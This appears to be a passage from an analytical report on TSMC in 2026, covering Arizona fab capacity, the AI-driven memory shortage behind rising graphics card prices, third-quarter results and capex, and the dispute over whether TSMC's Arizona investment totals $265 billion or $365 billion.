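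The government has the better case for the rest of this decade, since Taiwan will still have the newest nodes, most of the research and most of the packaging. But critics are worried about the longer term. In 2025 Chuang described the Arizona output as a simplified 4nm process for devices such as smartwatches, and by July 2026 the same fab was making dies for Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Arizona can catch up with Taiwan in importance faster than in technology, because customers don't always need the newest node.

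U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in January 2026 that he wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said in February that this was impossible.

Supporters of expansion can argue that the shield never depended only on scarcity, because the United States also trades heavily with Taiwan and hosts factories owned by Taiwan's largest company. Only a crisis could test either theory, and it would be rash to assume that chip supply will decide whether a country goes to war.

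### What Arizona could supply if Taiwan were cut off

China could stop Taiwan's chip production by cutting off its fuel imports, without damaging any fabs. The island imports almost all its fuel, gas generates about half its electricity, and it stores less than two weeks' supply of gas. In April 2026, during disruption in the Middle East, TSMC told analysts that the government had secured enough liquefied gas to last through at least May. TSMC keeps safety stocks of helium and other gases, but its fabs can't run without power.

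If that happened at the end of 2026, Arizona could keep making N4 wafers but not N3 or N2 chips, which together accounted for 41% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter. The 5nm family, which includes N4, accounted for 28%. If about a tenth of that still comes from outside Taiwan, as Hui He estimated in 2025, Arizona accounts for roughly 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue. The share may be higher, since the fab has had time to expand its output since that estimate.

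Few of those wafers would quickly become AI processors. Nvidia would have to find another company to package the dies, and moving a finished design to Intel's or Amkor's process would take many months. Chips with simpler packaging would be easier to finish, because South Korea and South-East Asia have packaging plants. Arizona would also lose the Taiwanese engineers who help solve its production problems, at least until the planned research centre can take over.

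The position should improve from 2027, when N3 production begins, and again once Amkor opens its Arizona plant. But TSMC planned for the first two fabs to make a combined 600,000 wafers a year, less than 4% of the roughly 16 million it could make worldwide in 2023. In the early 2030s, Arizona could perhaps keep the most important American users supplied, but it could not replace Taiwan for everyone else. Processors would also still need memory from suppliers concentrated in South Korea, and a war in the region could cut off that supply too.

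## The AI expansion and graphics card prices in 2026

Gaming graphics cards became much more expensive in 2026, and nearly all of them use a chip that TSMC makes. The AI expansion probably caused most of the increase, mainly by making memory scarce, and TSMC doesn't make memory. Higher wafer prices can account for only a few dollars of the increase on most cards.

Nvidia, AMD and Intel design the main chips in graphics cards. Companies such as Asus and Gigabyte mount these chips on circuit boards with memory and coolers, then sell the cards through shops. The chip designer announces a launch price, but shops can charge more when cards are scarce.

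### Prices from late 2025 to November 2026

The hardware site TechSpot looks for the cheapest in-stock card of each model in ten countries. The US prices below come from its July survey, TechSpot (2026), and its August survey, TechSpot (2026).

| Card | Launch price | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Jul 2026 | Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5060 | $299 | $290 | $300 | $340 | $450 |
| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti, 8GB | $379 | $340 | $350 | $360 | $500 |
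| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti, 16GB | $429 | $400 | $500 | $570 | $730 |
| Nvidia RTX 5070 | $549 | $480 | $550 | $600 | $800 |
| Nvidia RTX 5070 Ti | $749 | $730 | $1,000 | $960 | $1,050 |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | $999 | $980 | $1,400 | $1,250 | $1,550 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | $1,999 | $2,500 | $3,500 | $3,980 | $4,900 |
| AMD RX 9060 XT, 16GB | $349 | $350 | $400 | $450 | $460 |
| AMD RX 9070 XT | $599 | $580 | $700 | $690 | $750 |

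Measuring from November 2025 makes the rise in prices look larger. According to PC Gamer, these cards were scarce and expensive at launch, and many fell below their launch prices only towards the end of 2025.

Prices then rose in two waves. The first, in the winter, mostly affected cards with at least 16GB of memory. Apart from the RTX 5090, prices were flat on average across the ten countries between April and July. The second wave raised prices by 15% in the month to August, with Nvidia cards up 19% and AMD cards up 11%.

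Graphics card prices kept rising into the autumn. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports a 35% rise in three months. The RTX 5050, Nvidia's cheapest current model, went from $310 to $420 in the United States in one month. The RTX 5080 reached $2,000, twice its launch price, at the end of October (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*). A few days later, *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month* (Leong, 2026) relayed an unconfirmed report from China that card makers were about to add around $150 to the price of the RTX 5070 Ti and $400 to that of the RTX 5080. AMD had already raised its prices.

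Graphics card prices rose more in the United States than in most other countries. From July to August, the price of the RTX 5080 rose 24% there but only 12% in Germany. Chips and memory modules cost much the same wherever a card is sold, so part of the American increase must be due to local stocks and retailers.

### Signs of short supply

Nvidia and AMD don't publish how many graphics cards they ship, so outsiders have to judge supply from shops' stock. In February, Notebookcheck (2026) reported that the RTX 5070 Ti was suspected to be in severely short supply. By the autumn there were similar reports about the RTX 5090, and rumours that Nvidia had withdrawn it from shops altogether. The rumours were at least exaggerated, because in mid-November the American retailer Newegg had 21 versions available, 11 of which it sold itself, and the cheapest cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's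 *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

TechSpot reported in July that high prices had slowed sales of gaming graphics cards and that cards were staying on shelves for longer. When prices rise and sales slow, the product has usually become more expensive or harder to supply. The RTX 5090 is an exception because its 32GB of memory also makes it attractive for AI work.

### How AI made memory scarce

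Graphics cards use GDDR, a fast kind of memory. The companies that make it, mainly Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, also make DDR5 for ordinary computers and the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors. All three start out on similar production lines, so a manufacturer that makes more high-bandwidth memory has less capacity for the other two until it expands.

Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) attributes the higher card prices to enormous memory orders for AI data centres. DDR5 prices more than quadrupled in the eight months to July. Card prices rose far less, partly because memory is only one component and partly because shops were still selling cards they had bought months earlier. Retailers told TechSpot that their cost for a 16GB Nvidia card had risen 10 to 15% within a few weeks and that they would pass the increase on once the old stock ran out, and card prices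 jumped in August as they had predicted.

Nvidia sells the RTX 5060 Ti with either 8GB or 16GB of memory and the same graphics chip, so more expensive wafers would raise the price of both versions by about the same amount. From November to July, however, the US price of the 8GB version rose by $20 and that of the 16GB version by $170, which widened the gap between them from $60 to $210. The cost of the chip can't explain the wider gap, though buyers' preference for 16GB explains some of it.

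The test is less clear for August, when the 8GB version rose by $140 and the 16GB version by $160. Nvidia sells its partners the chip and memory together, and it had reportedly raised the price of the bundle. The bundle price doesn't show how much of the increase was for memory, so Nvidia could also have charged more for the chip. Median prices at Newegg also followed memory size only loosely. From June to August, the 12GB RTX 5070 rose by $240 while the 16GB RTX 5070 Ti did not change, according to Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026).

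Game console prices are further evidence. The price of Sony's PlayStation 5 has risen by $150 since mid-2025. The console has 16GB of graphics memory, but its main chip is made on an older TSMC node than current graphics cards use. More expensive storage chips also explain some of the increase.

### The cost of one graphics chip

Current cards all use nodes from TSMC's 5nm family. Nvidia's RTX 50 series uses 4N, a version adapted for Nvidia, and AMD's RX 9000 series uses N4. Intel's Arc B570 and B580 use N5. None of them needs the 3nm or 2nm wafers that are hardest to get.

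TSMC doesn't publish wafer prices, so any figure for the cost of a chip is an estimate. Suppose a 5nm-class wafer costs $18,000 and has 0.07 defects per square centimetre. The chip in the RTX 5080 has an area of about 378 square millimetres. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, equal to 187 such chips, but only about 153 fit because some space is lost at the round edge.

Each chip would have 0.26 defects on average (3.78 square centimetres times 0.07). If defects fall at random, about 77% of chips (e<sup>−0.26</sup>) would have none. That leaves 117 good chips at $154 each. The table applies the same assumptions to other cards.

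| Cards | Approximate chip area | Good chips per wafer | Cost per chip | Added by a 10% wafer price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 and 5060 Ti | 181 mm² | 300 | $60 | $6 |
| RTX 5070 | 263 mm² | 189 | $95 | $10 |
| RX 9070 and 9070 XT | 357 mm² | 127 | $142 | $14 |
| RTX 5070 Ti and 5080 | 378 mm² | 117 | $154 | $15 |
| RTX 5090 | 750 mm² | 41 | $440 | $44 |

The real cost of a chip is probably somewhat lower, because Nvidia and AMD can switch off a faulty section and sell the chip in a cheaper card. At $25,000 a wafer, the RTX 5080's chip would cost $214, and a 10% rise in the wafer price would add $21.

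An extra cost of $15 is about 1% of the RTX 5080's August price in the United States. Buyers might pay more than an extra $15 if Nvidia, the card maker and the shop each add their usual percentage. Even if together they tripled the extra cost, the card's price would rise by about $45, or 3%.

The 15% increase that TSMC was reportedly considering for 3nm wafers would not affect these cards directly. The same increase on 5nm-class wafers would add $23 to the cost of the RTX 5080's chip. Suddenly quadrupling the price, which Wei ruled out in July, would add about $460.

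### Wafers and memory compared

Before the August jump, TechSpot estimated that a tripling in the price of GDDR7, the memory in Nvidia's current cards, would add at least $250 to the price of 16GB cards and roughly $200 to that of 12GB cards. The table compares these estimates with the actual increases. The 8GB and 32GB estimates are scaled from the 16GB estimate.

| Card | US price rise from launch to August | Estimated effect of tripled memory prices | Estimated effect of a 10% wafer price rise |
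|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, 8GB | $121 | $125 | $6 |
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16GB | $301 | $250 | $6 |
| RTX 5070, 12GB | $251 | $200 | $10 |
| RTX 5070 Ti, 16GB | $301 | $250 | $15 |
| RTX 5080, 16GB | $551 | $250 | $15 |
| RTX 5090, 32GB | $2,901 | $500 | $44 |

The memory figures are estimated changes in the price of a card, while the wafer figures cover only the cost of the chip. Even if tripled to allow for mark-ups, the wafer figures would be far below the memory figures. TSMC would have to raise its wafer prices by about 160% to add $250 to the cost of an RTX 5080.

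If GDDR7 tripled in price, which is plausible after what happened to DDR5, memory could account for most of the increase on the first four cards. That would still leave about $300 of the RTX 5080's increase and about $2,400 of the RTX 5090's unexplained.

The RTX 5080 and RTX 5070 Ti have the same amount of memory and the same basic chip, though the RTX 5080 uses more of the chip. But by August, the RTX 5080's price had risen $250 more than the RTX 5070 Ti's. The RTX 5090 was so scarce and expensive that the RTX 5080 had in effect become Nvidia's top card for games, as TechSpot points out, so part of the RTX 5080's price probably reflects what enthusiasts are willing to pay. AI buyers compete directly for the RTX 5090, and by February its price had already risen 32% worldwide in about three months, Tom's Hardware reported.

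A comparison with AMD's cards suggests that wafers have little to do with the price increases. The RX 9070 XT and RTX 5070 Ti have chips of nearly the same size, made on the same family of nodes, and both cards have 16GB of memory. By August, the RX 9070 XT cost $151 more in the United States than at launch, half the RTX 5070 Ti's increase. The AMD card uses older GDDR6 memory, and TechSpot also cites AMD's different profit margins as a reason for the smaller increase. By November, AMD's price increases had begun to catch up.

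### Why Nvidia might favour other products

Nvidia has a strong incentive to put its wafers and memory into AI products. If one wafer yields 25 data centre processors that sell for $30,000 each, it supports $750,000 of sales. A wafer of 117 RTX 5080 chips supports about $117,000 at the launch price, or $181,000 at the August price. The gap is large, though these figures are rough because the processor and graphics card prices both include memory and other parts.

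The same incentive applies to memory, which Nvidia purportedly allocates by revenue per gigabyte, according to Tom's Hardware. At launch prices, the 16GB RTX 5060 Ti brought in $27 per gigabyte, compared with $47 for the 8GB version and $62 for the RTX 5080. If the report is right, the 16GB RTX 5060 Ti would be one of the first cards Nvidia cut. In the August survey, its U.S. price was 70% above its launch price, a larger increase than for any other card except the RTX 5090.

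Nvidia earns even more from professional cards. In July an RTX Pro 4500, with 32GB of memory and a processor comparable to the RTX 5080's, cost around $3,100, or $97 per gigabyte. Nvidia has not said that it moved chips or memory from gaming cards to these products, but it probably responded to the price difference, and the shortage of RTX 5090s is what one would expect if it did.

### Converting 5nm machines

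TSMC is converting N5 machines to make N3 chips, which leaves less capacity for current graphics cards. It also moves work between its N7, N5 and N3 lines, so counting N5 machines alone would not show how many wafers it can supply.

The 5nm family fell from 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter to 28% in the third, while the company's total revenue rose 16% in dollars. If wafers made up the same share of sales in both quarters, 5nm revenue was about level. Revenue is a rough measure of output, but 5nm output had apparently stopped growing, either because TSMC converted machines or because customers moved to newer nodes.

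That could make it harder for Nvidia and AMD to order more graphics chips, but it doesn't show that they received fewer. A shortage of 5nm wafers would also have raised the prices of both RTX 5060 Ti versions together, and they did not rise together before August. The conversion may have contributed to the later increases, when 8GB cards also became more expensive, but there is no good evidence so far that it did.

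### Packaging and ordinary cards

The packaging shortage hardly affects ordinary graphics cards, which don't need CoWoS because their memory chips are mounted separately on the circuit board. It might even help gamers a little, because Nvidia can sell a wafer of graphics chips without CoWoS but has no immediate use for an extra wafer of AI dies that TSMC can't package. If TSMC ended the shortage, Nvidia would have more reason to use its 5nm-class wafers for data centres, and AI processors would need still more memory.

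### Whether TSMC's expansion raised prices

Speaking about consumer markets in July, Wei told analysts that price-sensitive customers "are being challenged" by rising component prices and economic uncertainty, according to TSMC's transcript. Smartphone revenue had fallen 4% from the previous quarter. Wei did not mention graphics cards or memory, but memory prices had risen faster than those of almost any other component.

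His comment also shows that TSMC loses some business when memory is expensive, because customers who delay buying a phone or graphics card also delay buying the chip inside it. AI orders more than made up for the lost business in 2026.

The Arizona pledge probably did not cause the 15% jump in card prices between the July and August surveys, although TSMC announced it on 16 July. The pledge used no wafers or memory in those few weeks, and retailers were already paying more for cards because of memory.

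TSMC's wider expansion is more likely to have affected prices. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, so as TSMC makes more of them, memory manufacturers have more reason to prioritize it over the GDDR used in graphics cards. On the other hand, if TSMC had not expanded, AI companies would have bid harder for its wafers, and fewer might have been left for graphics chips. The expansion probably raised graphics card prices overall in 2026, because memory was scarcer than the chips. Even so, the underlying cause is demand for AI, to which TSMC is responding.

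### What would bring prices down

The 2nm fabs that TSMC pledged for Arizona will not lower graphics card prices soon, because most of them are unlikely to open before the 2030s and they will not make the 5nm-class chips used in current cards. The first Arizona fab does make N4 chips, but extra graphics chips are of little use without memory to go with them.

New fabs could indirectly help graphics card buyers in the next decade. As AI chip designers move to 2nm and newer nodes, TSMC may have more 3nm and 5nm capacity for other customers. Future graphics cards could also use 2nm chips, but they would be expensive. At an illustrative $30,000 a wafer, a chip the size of the RTX 5080's would cost about $256 with the same yield, two-thirds more than at $18,000.

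Memory manufacturers could help sooner by moving some production from high-bandwidth memory back to GDDR, though they have little reason to while AI customers pay so well. New memory factories, like TSMC's, take years to build. A fall in AI orders would probably lower prices fastest, because it would free up memory and make gamers more valuable to Nvidia again.

Shops would still take a while to pass on the savings. Old stock kept card prices down for months after memory prices began to rise, and retailers who bought cards at the high prices of late 2026 will be just as slow to lower their own prices.

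## October to December 2026, construction and the dispute over $365 billion

On 15 October TSMC reported another record quarterly profit and kept its 2026 budget at $60 billion to $64 billion. Seven weeks later it broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab. At the ceremony, President Trump announced a total investment of $365 billion, but within hours TSMC said the total was still $265 billion.

### Third-quarter results

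Third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, and net income rose 69% from a year earlier. Earnings per share were NT$29.43, up 8% from the second quarter, or 18% excluding the gain on Vanguard shares. Gross margin fell 1.3 points to 66.4%, mainly because TSMC was shipping more 2nm chips, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) explains. These chips rose from 3% to 8% of wafer revenue in one quarter, causing the margin dilution that Huang had predicted in July.

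TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion and a gross margin of 65% to 67%, according to the transcript published by 张. The midpoint of the revenue range would be 58% above revenue in the same quarter of 2025.

### What TSMC still had to spend in 2026

TSMC's capex in the third quarter was $13.8 billion, less than in the second. That brought the total for the first nine months to $40.6 billion, almost as much as the company spent in all of 2025.

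| Period | Capex |
|---|---|
| First quarter | $11.1 billion |
| Second quarter | $15.7 billion |
| Third quarter | $13.8 billion |
| Nine months | $40.6 billion |
| Fourth quarter, to reach $60 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Fourth quarter, to reach $64 billion | $23.4 billion |

TSMC would have to spend 41% more in the fourth quarter than in the third to reach the bottom of the range, and 70% more to reach the top. It repeated the range two weeks into the fourth quarter, when it must have known most of its delivery dates for the rest of the year, so it presumably had large payments to make.

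Late equipment deliveries are the main risk. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks, but in October Huang acknowledged that equipment was in short supply and said TSMC had prepared for this with its suppliers well in advance. Late deliveries accounted for about half of the budget cut in 2022. If delays push the 2026 total slightly below $60 billion, TSMC will probably spend the difference in 2027.

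TSMC has the money to build in Arizona. It reported about NT$920 billion in operating cash flow for the third quarter (SentiSense gives a slightly higher figure), twice its capital spending. At the end of September, it held $126 billion in cash and securities.

### Caution about 2027

Wei said that TSMC was planning prudently for 2027 because higher component prices and economic uncertainty were still hurting consumer markets. The third-quarter figures show only a little of this weakness. Revenue from consumer electronics fell 12% from the previous quarter, but it makes up 1% of the total. Smartphone revenue rose 10%, though TSMC makes the chips for many new phones shortly before they go on sale in the autumn. Revenue from high-performance computing grew 22%, and Wei remained as confident about AI as he had been.

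Huang said it was too early to give a capex figure for any year after 2026. He repeated that spending from 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher than in the previous three years, and said TSMC would keep investing on this scale for the next few years. That suggests the company does not expect spending to peak in 2026.

### The state of each Arizona facility

By early December, one Arizona fab was in production and four more were between groundbreaking and their first chips. The table covers the 12 planned facilities and the research centre.

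| Facility | Node | Stage | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | In production | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | Built, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction, first machines due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction since mid-2026 | No date |
| Fifth fab | Probably A14 | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No date |
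| Sixth fab | Newer than A16 | Planned | No date |
| First packaging plant | – | Construction due to start in 2027 | No date |
| Second packaging plant | – | Planned | No date |
| Four facilities added in July 2026 | 2nm and newer in the fabs | Planned | No date |
| Research centre | – | Planned | – |

The target of the third quarter of 2027 for the second fab is well supported. Wei gave that date on the October call, calling it slightly earlier than planned, and 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) also reports it. In December, GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) still gave the second half of 2027, the wider target TSMC had set in January. If TSMC meets the new date, N3 production in Arizona will begin less than a year after the end of 2026, the date it promised in 2022.

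Reports about the third fab are less consistent. In January, Focus Taiwan wrote that TSMC would start installing equipment there later in 2026, but Chen later reported that the first machines would arrive in September 2027. The earlier date almost certainly refers to the second fab, where TSMC was installing machines by October.

TSMC expects volume production at the second fab about a year after the machines began to arrive. At the same speed, the third fab would start in the second half of 2028. A start in 2029 seems more likely, because N2 will be new to the Arizona workforce and Taiwan's N-1 rule requires A14 to be in production there first.

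TSMC had planned six Arizona fabs by March 2025. It broke ground on the fifth 21 months later, carrying out part of that older pledge. Of the facilities planned before July 2026, only the sixth fab, the two packaging plants and the research centre had yet to start construction. TSMC had not announced a start for any of the four facilities it added in July.

### Whether the fifth fab will make the first 1.4nm chips

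Trump said at the ceremony that the fifth fab would be the first facility to make 1.4nm chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC’s Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). TSMC's announcement lists 4nm, 3nm, 2nm and A14 (1.4nm) for the Arizona site as a whole, as Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports. Trump was probably right about the fifth fab's node, because the third and fourth fabs are due to use N2 and A16, and A14 is the next full generation.

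He was very probably wrong that the fifth fab would be first. If it takes as long to build as the first fab did, it will open in mid-2030, about two years after A14 production is due to begin in Taiwan.

The N-1 rule could delay A14 production at the fab a little longer, because A14's successor might not enter production in Taiwan until around 2031. TSMC could install the machines and wait, start the fab on N2 or A16, or ask the government for an exception. The fab may not be the first in the United States to make chips with a 1.4nm label, since Intel is developing a process called 14A.

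The delay may not matter much to customers. Wei said in October that more of them were involved in developing A14 than had been for N2 at the same stage, and that he expected A14 to be the larger node. If so, demand for A14 should still be strong when an Arizona fab opens two or three years after the first one in Taiwan.

### The South Campus

The ceremony also marked the start of work on the South Campus, TSMC's name for the 902 acres it bought in January just south of its original site. The purchase enlarged the site by 80%, to about 2,030 acres. TSMC rounds this to 2,000, according to 三立新聞網's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026).

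In January TSMC said the second plot would help it build up an independent "gigafab cluster" in Arizona, Reuters reported. TSMC calls its largest fabs gigafabs, and a cluster of them can share engineers, suppliers, and plants for water and gases.

TSMC seems to have enough land for everything it has announced. Eight facilities on the original 1,129 acres would have had about 140 acres each, and 12 on the enlarged site will have about 170. These averages include roads, utilities and the research centre, but they are consistent with Wei's statement to shareholders in June that the two plots would last ten years.

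### 4 December in Phoenix

Wei and Trump shared the stage with the heads of some of TSMC's largest customers, including Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm. Wei joked that he had to invest another $100 billion every time he met the president, according to 张. He also told the customers he had no more wafers to give them. When Lisa Su of AMD spoke a few minutes later, she replied she couldn't leave the stage without asking for some.

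Reuters had a reporter in Phoenix, and its *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) describes Wei as announcing an additional $100 billion. Trump said he had just heard about it and that it had made the trip worthwhile. He then said several times that TSMC's total was $365 billion, and corrected Commerce Secretary Lutnick for saying $265 billion, the total Lutnick's department had published in July.

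News outlets reported the money as new. Stimson, for example, called it a surprise. TSMC then told Reuters that Wei had already mentioned the $100 billion on the July earnings call. "TSMC's official investment in Arizona remains US$265 billion," the company wrote in an email.

Reuters asked the White House about the difference, and an official repeated the $365 billion figure. The next day, the White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) gave the same figure. By then Trump's staff knew that TSMC disagreed, so the number in the release can't be a slip of the tongue.

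Accounts differ on what Wei said. IT之家's *台积电回应“对美投资追加1000亿美元* (2026) reports that he described the July increase from $165 billion to $265 billion, and that Trump then counted it again. Reuters reports that Wei presented the $100 billion as a further addition. The joke supports Reuters' account, because it makes little sense unless this meeting had also cost him $100 billion. Wei probably repeated the July pledge in words that made it sound new, and Trump took him literally.

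Trump credited tariffs for the investment. He said the companies at the ceremony had two years before tariffs reached 200%, and that goods made in the United States would be exempt. That period would end in December 2028, when TSMC should have two Arizona fabs in production, or three if work on the third goes very well. If imposed, a duty that high would make TSMC's duty-free quota far more valuable than it was in July.

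### Why $265 billion is the better figure

Only two additions of $100 billion appear in the formal announcements, as the U.S. Department of Commerce set out in July.

| Announcement | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Plan of April 2024 | – | $65 billion |
| March 2025 | $100 billion | $165 billion |
| July 2026 | $100 billion | $265 billion |
| December 2026, according to the White House | $100 billion | $365 billion |
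| December 2026, according to TSMC | Nothing | $265 billion |

The number of planned facilities supports TSMC's position. Each earlier $100 billion pledge included new ones: five and a research centre in March 2025, and four more in July 2026. On 4 December, according to Reuters, the plan was still for 12 facilities and a research centre. Nobody had named any new facilities for a further $100 billion, which should have paid for at least three or four.

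TSMC also had little to gain by understating its plans, since it was contradicting a president who had just threatened 200% tariffs and had come that day to celebrate its factory. Its duty to investors still gave it a strong reason to contradict him, because shareholders would want to know about another $100 billion of spending. Wei had also promised in June never to announce more American investment without the Taiwanese government's approval.

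The White House could be counting investment that TSMC has discussed privately. In October the company was studying a site in Texas and talking to Musk about TeraFab, and either could lead to more American investment. But Trump spoke of Arizona. The White House has not identified any project behind the extra money, and until TSMC announces one, the $365 billion total includes the July pledge twice.

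The South Campus is not evidence for the larger total either, although Trump connected the two. TSMC bought the land before the July pledge, when it still planned to invest $165 billion.

### From 78,000 jobs to more than 100,000

The two sides also published different job forecasts. TSMC's three figures add up to 78,000 jobs. The White House expects more than 100,000 direct jobs, including 43,000 in construction and 18,000 for technicians and engineers, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

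| Type of job | TSMC | White House, 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | More than 40,000 | 43,000 |
| At the site after construction | More than 18,000 | 18,000 technicians and engineers |
| Indirect | More than 20,000 | Not given |
| Total | More than 78,000 | More than 100,000, all direct |

TSMC's figure of 40,000 counts temporary construction jobs over a building programme of many years, not the number of people working there at once. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) puts the construction workforce at 12,000 to 15,000. If 13,000 people worked on the site at a time for ten years and each stayed for three, about 43,000 people would have held a construction job there.

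TSMC gave the same figure of 40,000 construction jobs in March 2025, when it planned to invest $165 billion and expected the jobs within four years. The planned investment has since grown by 60%, so either the old forecast was too high or the new one is too low. Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026) says that 30,000 construction workers have already worked on the project. If that is right, the final number should be well above 40,000, because TSMC has yet to start building more than half of the planned facilities.

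The 18,000 jobs at the site are the ones that should last. Reuters describes them as new jobs at TSMC, while Evertiq refers to "on-site employees", which could include existing workers and perhaps suppliers' staff. TSMC employed more than 3,500 people in Arizona in July, so if the 18,000 includes them, the increase would be at most about 14,500. The forecast is plausible for a site of this size, since nine fabs with about 2,000 employees each, like the first three, would need 18,000 people, not counting the packaging plants and the research centre.

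Indirect jobs are those at suppliers and other businesses that depend on the site. Forecasters usually estimate them with an economic model, and the result depends heavily on how far from the site they count and whether the workers would otherwise have had jobs elsewhere. The 20,000 figure is therefore the least certain of TSMC's three and the hardest to check later.

The White House total is difficult to explain because its two named categories add up to 61,000, which leaves at least 39,000 direct jobs without a description. Counting TSMC's 20,000 indirect jobs as direct would still leave at least 19,000 unexplained. The extra $100 billion doesn't account for the gap, because the White House's figures for construction workers, technicians and engineers are almost the same as TSMC's.

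Before the ceremony, the administration had expected only about 21,000 jobs after construction, more than 10,000 of them direct and 11,000 indirect. That forecast left out construction workers and may have covered only part of the site, which would explain some of the difference from the later total of 100,000. It is closer to TSMC's figure of 38,000 direct and indirect jobs than 100,000 is to any figure TSMC has published.

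Trump also said that American chipmaking lost 200,000 jobs between 1990 and 2016. If so, 18,000 permanent jobs in Arizona would replace about 9% of them.
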